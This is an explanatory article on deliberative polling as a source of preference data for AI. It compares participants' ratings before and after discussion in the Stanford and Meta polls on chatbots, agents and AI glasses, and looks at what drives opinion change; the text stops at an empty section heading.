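# Ratings before and after deliberation as preference data for AI

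## How a deliberative poll works and how its ratings differ from ordinary AI preference data

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample of the public about an issue, give the participants balanced information and a few hours to discuss it, and then ask them the same questions again. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers have used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, on subjects including Korean unification and the management of a Polish football stadium.

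Since 2023 the lab has also applied the method to AI. Meta, which calls its polls with the lab Community Forums, lists one on chatbots in October 2023, one on AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) in October 2024, and an industry-wide one on agents in November 2025. AI developers have a reason to look at the results because they already train their systems on human judgments. People usually give those judgments once, but participants in a deliberative poll answer the same question before and after hearing the arguments. Whether either answer is a good guide for AI behavior depends partly on how the organizers obtain it.

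### What the method is for

An ordinary poll records what people think now, however little they have thought about it. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe a deliberative poll as a glimpse of a hypothetical public that knows and cares more about the issue than the real public does. The real public has little incentive to study policy, because one person's opinion makes no appreciable difference to the outcome and most people have other things to do. Political scientists call this rational ignorance.

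Fishkin writes in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* that the aim of a deliberative poll is to learn "what the public would think, under good conditions for thinking about the issue". Good conditions include access to accurate, evidence-based points for and against each option, enough time to discuss them in depth, and a real chance to get questions answered. The opinions people hold at the end are their considered judgments. Fishkin does not expect participants to become experts. In his view, experts can estimate what a policy will do, but whether it should go ahead also depends on values, and experts who do not consult the public have to get those values from another source.

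He also rejects the jury as a model. A jury is too small for a statistical test of whether it resembles the population or whether its opinions changed, and jurors feel pressure to conform. A deliberative poll therefore needs a sample of several hundred people and doesn't require them to agree.

### The October 2023 poll on chatbots

Meta, the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team ran the October 2023 forum in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) treat the forum as four separate polls, because the organizers recruited each national sample independently and participants deliberated in their own country's language.

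Recruitment began with the polling firm YouGov, which interviewed roughly 4,000 adults in each country from its online panels. People join these panels by choice, so YouGov relies on matching and weighting to make its samples representative. It asked everyone whether they would take part in a series of online discussions, and 5,476 people said they were interested. The organizers invited 3,974 of them to deliberate and set the other 1,502 aside as a control group, meaning people who answer both surveys but do not deliberate. In the end 1,545 people deliberated and completed both surveys: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. The control group came to 1,108. (The counts wobble a little within the report. The US control group numbers 238 in the recruitment figures and 244 in the tables of ratings.)

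Participants took the first survey before any briefing. It centered on proposals, the lab's word for statements about what should be done, such as "AI chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default." Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) through 5 (in the middle) to 10 (strongly support), or answered "don't know". A few items had a different format; for example, participants chose from a list how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot. The survey also included five factual questions, such as what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, so that the researchers could later check whether participants had learned anything.

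Participants then received a 50-page information pack on how chatbots work and what the sessions would cover, according to Democracy Technologies, whose reporter observed the forum. An advisory committee vetted the materials, which set out arguments for and against the 38 proposals on the agenda, and the organizers also made video versions. Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the discussion topics with the Stanford team. Participants could judge the proposals, but the process had no stage for writing their own.

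The discussions took place over a weekend on Stanford's own video platform, in 166 small groups. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how the platform runs a group. The software randomly assigns people who have logged in to rooms of about 8 to 15, although latecomers tend to end up in the same rooms. No human moderator is present. Participants click a button to join a visible queue to speak, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds by default. Anyone who stays silent for a set time, typically three minutes, gets a private on-screen prompt to speak. The arguments for and against the current proposal stay on the screen, and the group can vote to move on when it has finished with them.

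The platform's designers took several of these rules from the lab's guidelines for human moderators. Groups do not take a show of hands on the proposals or seek consensus. The software does not correct false statements, so a mistake stands until another participant or an expert objects to it. The automation had some drawbacks in 2023. The Democracy Technologies reporter saw speakers who did not realize they could give up unused time, which left stretches of silence, and some people who kept their cameras off and never spoke.

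The schedule gave each participant 3.8 hours in small groups. Gelauff and colleagues count 3,243 hours of attendance by the 1,602 people who were in at least one room, or about two hours each. That average includes people who dropped out before the second survey, so those in the published results probably attended for somewhat longer. This is still a modest amount of discussion for 38 proposals.

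Near the end of a session, each group prepares questions for a panel of experts. Members submit questions, rank them, suggest edits to one another's wording, and choose two to send to the panel. In October 2023, six AI experts answered the groups' questions in a plenary session on each of the two days. Meta expects its panelists to clear up contested points, raise trade-offs the groups may have missed, and correct misinformation from the discussions.

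After the weekend, the participants took the second survey, which asked them to rate the same proposals on the same scale. Fishkin compares the questionnaire to a secret ballot, since nobody in the group learns how anyone else answered and the pressure to conform is weaker than in a jury room. Chang and colleagues regard every rating in the second survey as a considered judgment, including the many that did not change, because participants who kept their opinions did so after hearing the counterarguments.

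The control group answered both surveys over the same period without the briefing, the discussions or the experts. If a chatbot scandal had been in the news that month, opinions might have shifted in both groups, and a researcher without a control group could have attributed the whole shift to deliberation.

YouGov then weighted the participants and the controls separately, so that each group matched its country's population on age, gender and education. People from groups underrepresented in the sample get a weight above 1, so their ratings count for more in the averages, while people from overrepresented groups get a weight below 1. For example, if someone with a weight of 1.3 rates a proposal 3 and someone with a weight of 0.7 rates it 8, the plain average is 5.5, but the weighted average is (1.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8) ÷ 2, or 4.75.

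### Preference data, reward models and specifications

AI developers collect human judgments differently. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions in a useful form. Developers therefore train it further, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data, which are human judgments of which AI behavior is better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

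A statistical survey that shares Lambert's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives a typical example of preference data from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, and the record consists of the question, the two answers and that choice.

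The reward model has to turn many such choices into scores. The usual assumption is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has seen, and any quirk in the original judgments carries over into those scores.

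Developers can also write a specification, which states how an AI system should behave, for example that a chatbot must tell users it is not human. Human raters can follow it when they compare answers, and engineers can test a model against it. A proposal in a deliberative poll is much more like a line from a specification than like a pair of answers. Meta had a similar idea in 2023. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) writes that Meta's forum was to discuss principles that generative AI chatbots could reflect.

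### One comparison against two ratings

The two kinds of data differ first in what people judge. The person in the PRISM example chose between two finished answers to one question. A poll participant who gives 8 to "AI chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default" has endorsed a general rule without seeing any answer that follows or breaks it. The rating covers far more situations than the choice, but it does not establish which of two particular replies is better.

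Deliberative polls and ordinary preference data also differ in how many people judge the same item. The annotators who supply preference data mostly judge different prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and presented it as the first preference dataset with any such overlap. In the October 2023 poll, all participants in a country rated the same proposals, so each proposal has several hundred ratings from a sample chosen to resemble the population.

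The most important difference here is that a deliberative poll asks people to rate the same items twice, while an annotator normally judges a pair of answers once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the standard procedure assumes that each person has a preference and that the task captures it. To check whether the preference is stable, researchers have to show the same person the same item in more than one session. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of this sort, in which ten people repeated comparisons of two chatbot answers after three days. They favored the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Where they had at first called one answer only slightly better, they stayed on the same side in 17 of 29. The sample is very small, but these preferences changed without anyone giving the participants new arguments.

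Participants in a deliberative poll answer the same questions twice, and in between they receive a briefing, discuss the questions and hear from experts. The invented record below shows how one American participant might appear in the data. Its proposals are shortened from the real ones.

| Proposal | First-wave rating | Second-wave rating | Change | Survey weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1.3 |
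| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.3 |
| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside it | Don't know | 6 | none | 1.3 |
| Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1.3 |

The weight is the same in every row because it is assigned to the participant. No change can be calculated for the third row because "don't know" is not a point on the scale, even though the participant went from having no opinion to having a mild one.

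A developer using such a record has to decide which column of ratings to use. On the first proposal, the first-wave rating is neutral about using someone's past conversations without telling them, and the second-wave rating is against it. A rule based on the first-wave ratings could therefore permit this practice, while one based on the second-wave ratings could forbid it.

The reason for the −2 is also unclear. The participant may have heard a good argument about privacy, or may have been unsure all along and might have answered 3 the second time without any discussion, much as people in the three-day test switched sides between sessions. One person's record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the answer affects how much weight a developer should give the change.

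## What deliberative polls on AI found before and after discussion

Results for a whole sample are easier to interpret than one participant's record. The Stanford lab's main polls on AI up to the end of 2025 were these:

| Date | Countries | Participants | Control group | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 | How chatbots should deal with users |
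| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 1,033 | How AI agents should deal with users |
| October 2025 | United States, plus a Colorado sample | 202 and 52 | 273 and 67 | Colorado's AI law |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Not given | AI agents (the Industry-Wide Forum) |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 580 | Size not given | AI wearables, mainly glasses |

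Sources give different participant counts for the same polls. For the 2024 poll, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* gives 887 people, and Chang and colleagues give "nearly 900". Gelauff and colleagues, who count everyone who entered a discussion room, give 911. The 580 for the wearables poll combines the 319 Americans and 261 Indians in the full reports from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's press release, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, gives 300 and 250, and Meta gives the total as 550. The Colorado counts are harder to reconcile. Gelauff and colleagues list 186 people for what is apparently the same event, under September 2025. That is fewer than the lab reports, although counting everyone who entered a room should give more.

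The same software has hosted other discussions of AI. Gelauff and colleagues' catalog includes one on AI regulation in Taiwan in March 2024 (468 people), one on AI for teenagers in the United States in July 2025 (410), and one on AI in Brazil's public legal aid in December 2025 (226). The catalog mixes deliberative polls with other exercises, some of them educational, so these three may not all have followed the full method.

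The later polls involved about as little discussion per person as the 2023 one. Participants spent about two hours each in small groups in 2024 and about 1.7 hours in each of the November 2025 polls, as calculated from Gelauff and colleagues' figures. Participants in the wearables poll could also question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials, and 56.5% of those in the United States and 85.2% of those in India used it.

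The lab usually reports a result both as an average rating and as the percentages of people who were opposed, in the middle, in favor or unsure. It calls a change statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which means that a change at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if opinion had not shifted. The 2023 poll covered 38 proposals in four countries, or 152 comparisons, so chance alone would make about eight of them significant. The before-and-after tables cover only participants, so the changes they show include any that also occurred in the control group.

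### Opinions that moved a lot

In 2023 participants chose how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. Chang and colleagues report the percentage who chose each option, shown here as first survey → second survey:

| When the chatbot should tell users | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 28.0 → 27 | 19.9 → 12 | 21.6 → 6 | 33.6 → 19 |
| Every few questions or so | 18.5 → 22 | 26.6 → 35 | 29.4 → 43 | 27.2 → 37 |
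| When they first register | 37.3 → 43 | 47.3 → 49 | 39.3 → 45 | 30.4 → 39 |
| Never | 11.9 → 4 | 4.2 → 3 | 5.2 → 5 | 5.5 → 3 |

Before the discussions, the most popular option in the United States was for chatbots to identify themselves in every reply, but afterwards it ranked third. Support for this option also fell in Germany and Spain. It hardly changed in Brazil, where support fell instead for the view that chatbots never need to identify themselves. After discussion, participants still wanted chatbots to identify themselves, but less often.

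The order of the American options is less certain than the fall from 33.6% to 19%. The American sample had 393 participants, so each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, and the top two options in each survey were closer together than that. No option had a majority in any country before or after discussion.

The wearables poll produced some changes of similar size. It asked about AI glasses, which can process and record what is around the wearer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that Americans' average rating for letting workplaces and schools decide how people use the glasses there rose from 6.53 to 7.83, and support rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. The average rating for having no rules fell from 3.42 to 2.29 for workplaces and schools, and from 4.24 to 3.20 for public places.

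In these American examples the average had already been on the same side of the scale, and deliberation pushed it further. Some of the Indian averages crossed the midpoint. One proposal would have the glasses process the wearer's surroundings all the time and record without the wearer's involvement. Indian participants leaned toward it at first, with an average of 5.67, and leaned against it afterwards, at 4.40. Support fell from 52.5% to 39.4%. (In the text of its report on India, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives the second figure as 29.4%. That must be a slip, because the percentages in the table add up to 100 only with 39.4.)

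A change can also matter because it creates a majority. In 2023, approval of chatbots taking information from organizations in the user's own country rose after deliberation from 48% to 59% in the United States and from 42% to 51% in Germany. Approval of chatbots drawing their perspectives from the country that created them rose from 44.6% to 57.7% in the United States and from 41.4% to 51.4% in Germany. A company that adopted only proposals with majority support would have rejected both based on the first survey and accepted them based on the second, although the German majorities are so thin that a different sample might not have produced them.

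Some large changes favored giving AI systems more latitude, and others favored giving them less. In the 2023 poll, opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user grew in all four countries, but so did support for several proposals that allowed personalization with safeguards. Broxmeyer puts the biggest shifts in that poll at 20.5%.

### Opinions that barely moved

Changes of a full point or more were unusual. The lab published before-and-after averages for 27 proposals about AI glasses, and the median change, ignoring direction, was about a third of a point in both countries. Twelve of the 27 changes were statistically significant in the United States, and nine were in India. Chance alone would produce only one or two in each country, so deliberation, or something else that happened between the surveys, moved opinion. But on most proposals, any movement was too small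 for samples of this size to detect.

Some of the opinions that changed least were strong ones. Americans rated the idea of governments deciding how people use AI glasses in private at 2.30 before deliberating and 2.33 after. Indian participants rated the proposal that wearers should control when the glasses process their surroundings, and that the glasses should record only when told to, at 7.82 before and 7.95 after. On both questions, a developer would reach the same conclusion from the ratings before or after deliberation.

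In the 2023 poll, countries differed on whether chatbots should use additional data, such as a user's online activity, to personalize their replies, and deliberation changed their ratings little. The averages went from 7.01 to 6.73 in Brazil, from 4.04 to 3.92 in Germany, from 5.74 to 5.88 in Spain and from 5.18 to 5.07 in the United States, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Brazil and Germany were almost three points apart before deliberation and still 2.8 points apart afterward. For a developer using these ratings, the choice of country therefore matters far more on this question than the choice between the surveys before and after deliberation.

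Adding the words "with the permission of the user" to that proposal changed its ratings much more than the discussions did. In the first survey, before any briefing, the added words raised the German average from 4.04 to 5.81 and the American average from 5.18 to 6.58, so participants seem to have already known that permission mattered to them.

The average rating can stay the same even when individuals change their opinions, for example if 50 participants go up two points and another 50 go down two. The published tables do not show how often this happened. It may have happened in the American answers on whether AI glasses should work out what to record and then ask the wearer's permission. The average hardly changed, from 5.57 to 5.61, but support rose by 4.7 percentage points and opposition by 3.5, mostly because far fewer people answered "don't know".

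The lab also asked about the same proposal set ten years in the future, when many people would be wearing AI glasses. The American average for this version fell from 5.60 to 5.17, a change that was not statistically significant either (p = 0.080). Still, the two versions are close enough in meaning that the contrast suggests a shift of a few tenths of a point may depend on how the question was framed. The results on always-on recording were more consistent, since Americans moved against it in both versions, by 0.76 and 0.61 points.

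### Countries that moved in opposite directions

Participants in both countries of the wearables poll rated several answers to the question of who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. They could support more than one. The average ratings were:

| Who should decide | US, first survey | US, second survey | India, first survey | India, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, following social norms | 6.76 | 7.06 | 7.42 | 6.91 |
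| Governments | 4.05 | 4.25 | 6.53 | 7.05 |
| Companies | 3.06 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 5.70 |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 3.02 | 2.69 | 6.19 | 5.07 |
| Nobody (no rules) | 4.24 | 3.20 | 4.91 | 4.12 |

After discussion, support for letting people decide for themselves rose slightly among Americans and fell among Indians. Indians had favored individual choice well ahead of government rules in the first survey, but narrowly favored government rules in the second. Americans favored individual choice by a wide margin both times. A company that averaged the two countries together would have found almost no change in support for individual choice and missed the shift in each country.

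The American rise of 0.30 points could easily be chance on its own (p = 0.163), while the Indian fall of 0.50 probably isn't (p = 0.012). Whether the countries diverged depends on the difference between the two changes, which is 0.80 points. Based on the published p-values, this difference is about 2.7 times its standard error. A gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the two populations had moved by the same amount. But this is only one of 27 proposals, and searching that many makes a gap this large more likely to turn up by chance.

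The Indian sample may also be less representative of the general population than the lab says. Most Indians live in rural areas, but 63% of the participants lived in urban ones, 45% were graduates and only 5% were over 54. The Indian ratings may fairly reflect the views of younger, educated people in cities, who are also among those more likely to buy AI glasses.

In the 2023 poll, Brazilian and Spanish participants moved in opposite directions on some proposals. Agreement that chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organizations, even where these conflict with local or national ones, fell in Brazil from 70.0% to 62.4% and rose in Spain from 47.1% to 55.1%. This narrowed the gap between the countries from 23 points to seven. Chang and colleagues mark the Brazilian change as statistically significant but not the Spanish one. On whether chatbots meant for amusement should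 be unpredictable and edgy, the Spanish average rose significantly, from 5.55 to 6.11, while the Brazilian average fell from 6.12 to 5.85, a change that could be due to chance.

Broxmeyer writes that opinions in the 2023 poll often moved toward consensus, as they did on international organizations. Opinions in the wearables poll did not always do so. Indian and American views on government rules for AI glasses in public were 2.5 points apart before the discussions and 2.8 points apart after. This is unsurprising because participants never hear the other country's arguments from the people who hold them.

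Opinions also moved in different directions between polls. In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose in all four countries, by as much as 10.6 points in Spain. In 2024, a similar statement about AI lost approval, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the center that houses the lab. The reason could be the different countries, the briefing's focus on agents instead of chatbots, or the year between the polls.

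### AI agents and Colorado's law

The polls on agents covered how much an AI system should do on its own. In 2024 participants rated 19 proposals. Stanford CDDRL found that they preferred agents that let users actively choose what the agent remembers over agents that remember by default or ask only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to be open about the tasks they complete. Participants also found it more acceptable for an agent to help with someone's real-life relationships if the other person knew about it.

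Serban, in *Deliberating AI in India*, reports that Indian participants' approval of letting users select and update an agent's memory settings rose by 17.9% after deliberation, the largest increase for any proposal. Support for agents prompting users on their own initiative also rose, but support for agents acting autonomously fell where the proposal did not ensure transparency. So after deliberation, participants distinguished more sharply between agents based on whether users know what the agent is doing.

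The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 took up similar questions with more companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside organizations including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions as experts.

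Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to autonomy if the agent had to get final approval from the user, or if there were privacy safeguards. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture over standardized ones, as long as the agent asks the user about their culture instead of guessing it from location or language.

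These findings agree well with those of 2024, and India took part in both polls. They are less informative about the effect of deliberation, because Meta and the lab announced them without figures and mostly described participants' final views. Participants may well have been wary of medical agents before the briefing, in which case an ordinary survey would have produced the same advice at lower cost. The discussions are more likely to have changed participants' openness to autonomy with safeguards, since the lab says they expressed it while deliberating, but that is not a before-and-after measurement.

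The lab planned a larger forum for 2026. Alice Siu, its associate director, said more companies were joining and that the discussions would cover a wider range of questions about agents.

The October 2025 poll was about AI law, not how an AI product should treat its users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that Congress had not legislated on AI, while the vast majority of states had introduced bills. The lab built the poll around proposals in one of these bills, the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI. Participants discussed their use in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and deploy the algorithms.

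This makes the Colorado poll a weaker source of guidance for chatbots and agents than the others. A view on what a landlord's software supplier should be liable for does not provide a rule for how a model should answer a question. The poll is unusual in having a separate sample from the state whose law was under discussion. But that sample has only 52 people, so its margin of error is about 14 points on any percentage near 50, and it could show only a very large difference between Colorado and the rest of the country.

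### Whether AI has positive effects

The lab has asked one question in three of the polls, which makes it possible to compare years as well as surveys. It combines participants' answers on whether AI has a positive impact on their everyday life, their work environment and their personal life. The percentages who thought so were:

| Poll | Country | First survey | Second survey | Change in points |
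|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 | +4.6 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 | +8.8 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 | +4.6 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3 | 83.1 | +11.7 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 | +8.4 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 | +1.1 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 | +11.8 |
| 2025 (wearables) | India | 77.7 | 82.3 | +4.6 |
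| 2025 (wearables) | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 | +9.0 |

The figure rose in all 11 samples, though the rise in South Africa was so small that it may not be meaningful. No other result in these polls is as consistent. Participants could have been influenced by better information about what AI can do, or by having a pleasant weekend discussing it at the invitation of a company that sells it. These two effects can't be separated using the table.

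The discussions evidently made some criticisms of AI more convincing and others less so. In 2023, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0% in the United States and from 52.6% to 63.9% in Spain. More people in all four countries agreed that chatbots raise concerns about privacy and data security. Fewer agreed that chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically.

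The American participants in the wearables poll also raised some ratings and not others. The percentage who thought AI glasses would be valuable for developing skills in office jobs rose from 44.9% to 54.5%. But their average rating of whether the glasses would help them do what they needed to do at work stayed at 4.7, which is slightly negative.

More people were also using AI by the second survey. The proportion of Americans who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% in 2023, and Stanford CDDRL reports that AI use in Turkey rose from nearly 70% to 84% in 2024. Some of the new enthusiasm may therefore have come from trying the products rather than from the discussions.

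The differences between years are larger than many of the changes from before to after deliberation. In the United States, the share of participants who saw AI as positive before deliberating fell from 49.8% in 2023 to 38.2% in a new sample in 2025. This fall of 11.6 points is about three times the standard error for samples of this size, so it is unlikely to be an accident of who took part. After deliberating, 54.4% of the 2023 sample saw AI as positive, compared with 47.2% of the 2025 sample, which is lower than where the 2023 sample started. (The lab's text gives the difference between the two results after deliberation as 9.7 points, but it is 7.2.)

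India's figure was also lower in the first survey of 2025 (77.7%) than in the second survey of 2024 (83.1%). But it was higher than in the first survey of 2024, so the comparison gives no sign that Indians in general had come to view AI less favorably. The figures from the two second surveys were less than a percentage point apart.

The American figures show that the date of a poll can matter as much to a developer as whether participants deliberated. A developer who relied on the second survey from 2023 would have overestimated American goodwill toward AI in 2025, whichever later survey is used for comparison. The people surveyed in 2025 were a different sample, so the figures do not show whether the 2023 participants lost the enthusiasm they had gained. Finding out would require surveying the 2023 participants again.

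## What changes people's ratings and how long the change lasts

Between the two surveys, a participant in the 2023 poll on chatbots accepted an invitation, received a 50-page briefing, perhaps talked about it at home, spent several hours in small groups, listened to experts and was exposed to the news of those weeks. Any of these could have changed a rating. The first survey could have changed it too, since a question about romantic relationships with chatbots may make people think about the subject for the first time.

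The control group accounts for the effects of the first survey and the news, but it doesn't show which part of the deliberation process changed people's ratings. A developer has practical reasons to want to know. If the briefing causes most of the change, a company could send it to far more people and skip the weekend. If people simply adopt the majority view in their group, their second-wave ratings depend on who happened to be in the room and are hard to call considered judgments.

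### Separating the discussions from the rest of the event

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, built an experiment into a deliberative poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 132 participants considered whether the local airport should expand, maintain or end its passenger service, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue they get from new businesses. Everyone received an invitation and a briefing on both issues. The researchers randomly assigned some groups to spend Saturday morning on the airport (64 people) and the rest to spend it on revenue sharing (68 people). They surveyed everyone at midday, before the groups swapped issues.

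At that point the two halves differed only in which issue they had discussed and questioned experts about. If the invitation, the briefing or conversations at home had produced the change, the two halves should have changed by the same amount on each issue.

On revenue sharing they did not. The researchers measured opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, on which higher numbers mean a stronger preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over leaving each town in control of its own revenue:

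| Group | Change from recruitment to midday Saturday | Change from midday Saturday to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue sharing first | +0.313 | +0.090 |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.012 | +0.318 |

Each half moved by about the same amount when it discussed the issue. (The manuscript's text assigns the first column's figures to the wrong groups, so the figures here follow its table.) A second measure, which compared voluntary or encouraged sharing with compulsory sharing, gave a weaker result. The two halves did not differ significantly on it by midday, but the half that discussed revenue sharing in the afternoon then moved further.

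The airport results were different. By midday, the people who had discussed the airport had moved 0.168 away from expansion, and those who had not discussed it had moved 0.085 in the same direction. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.392), and neither group moved much afterward. Farrar and colleagues think most of this smaller change happened before anyone arrived, while people were reading the briefing and talking to friends and family.

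Their explanation is that the airport was already familiar. The main regional newspaper had run 74 articles about it in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Participants also knew more about the airport at the start, so they had less to learn. With only two issues to compare, this explanation is a plausible guess. If it is right, it also applies to AI. Few people in 2023 had a settled view on which organizations' perspectives a chatbot should present, so discussion could change their minds. As such questions become familiar, the same weekend of discussion should change fewer ratings.

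Discussion also affected how well people's rankings fitted a shared order of the options. With three or more options, a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. This cannot happen if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. In the half that discussed revenue sharing first, the share of people whose rankings fitted the best such line rose from 47% to 78% by midday, compared with a rise from 56% to 63% in the other half. A company choosing among several rules for its chatbot would find the later rankings easier to use, because they are more likely to produce a clear winner.

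Each session in the experiment combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, so Farrar and colleagues could not tell which of the two changed people's minds.

### Information without discussion

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) compared deliberation with information alone in a larger experiment in Tanzania, reported in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*. They asked a national sample of about 2,000 adults what the government should do with the country's recently discovered natural gas, which was worth roughly 15 times its GDP. They showed 702 of them a 30-minute video with the arguments for and against various policies. They then invited 401 of the 702, chosen at random, to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. The rest of the sample received neither treatment. Interviewers phoned all the groups some weeks later and reached 93% of the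 original sample.

The video alone had no significant effect on any of the five policy questions. Deliberation changed opinion on four of them. Support for selling the gas abroad and for spending the proceeds on social services each rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and support for handing out the money as cash fell by about the same amount. Support for public oversight of the revenue rose by 0.14 standard deviations. (If ratings on a 0–10 scale had a standard deviation of 3, a change of 0.3 standard deviations would be 0.9 points.) On the fifth question, whether to save the money or spend it soon, people strongly preferred spending it soon both before and after the event.

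Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, rather than information, drove these effects. Their evidence that deliberation mattered is stronger than their evidence that information did not. The people who went to Dar es Salaam spent two days on the subject and questioned nationally known experts, so they received much more information than a half-hour video contains. Their scores on a quiz about the gas rose by over 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for those who only saw the video. The experiment is good evidence that a short briefing is a poor substitute for a deliberative poll, but it doesn't show whether two days of reading and lectures, with no discussion, would also have changed opinions.

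Fishkin, who devised the method, is an author of both experiments. Random assignment limits how much an author's hopes can influence such results, but a similar test by researchers with no stake in deliberative polling would be useful. So would a test about AI, since nobody has yet split an AI poll in this way.

### What participants learned about chatbots

The 2023 poll's five factual questions, all of which the briefing answered, give less direct evidence about what changes ratings. For each question, the table gives the change Chang and colleagues found in the percentage of people who answered correctly. The last row shows how many of 36 proposals had a change in ratings that differed significantly from the control group's.

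| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot can be used for | +5.4 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +6.9 |
| What the challenges of using one are | +3.2 | +12.6 | +13.2 | +12.2 |
| How chatbots work | −1.7 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.8 |
| What it means for one to hallucinate | +7.4 | +20.5 | +16.4 | +15.6 |
| What data large language models train on | +4.4 | +13.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
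| Average gain | +3.7 | +11.4 | +9.5 | +9.5 |
| Proposals that changed relative to controls | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 |

The largest gain in every country was on hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to present made-up information as fact. On questions with a single right answer, the gains came with fewer "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that people were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge rather than giving up false beliefs.

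Many participants still lacked basic knowledge of AI when they gave their second-wave ratings. After the weekend, 60.0% of Germans could say what a hallucination was, but only 49.6% of Americans, 45.5% of Spaniards and 32.7% of Brazilians could. Barely a fifth of Spaniards knew what data the models train on. A rating of which sources a chatbot should draw on is less useful from someone who doesn't know that chatbots can invent sources, though people don't need to know how a chatbot was trained to judge reasonably whether it should hide that it is a bot.

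The knowledge gains show that people learned something, but they are weak evidence that learning changed opinions. Spaniards and Americans learned the same amount on average, yet Spaniards changed their ratings on almost three times as many proposals. Brazilians learned the least but changed their ratings on more proposals than Americans did. Four countries are too few to rule out a link, and five questions measure only a little of what people might have learned. A more informative test would be whether the individuals who learned the most were also the ones who changed their ratings. Farrar and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls on other subjects, the participants who knew the most at the end had usually changed their views the most.

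Some of the learning may also have come from outside the event, since more participants had tried a chatbot by the second survey.

### Whether groups push people toward the majority

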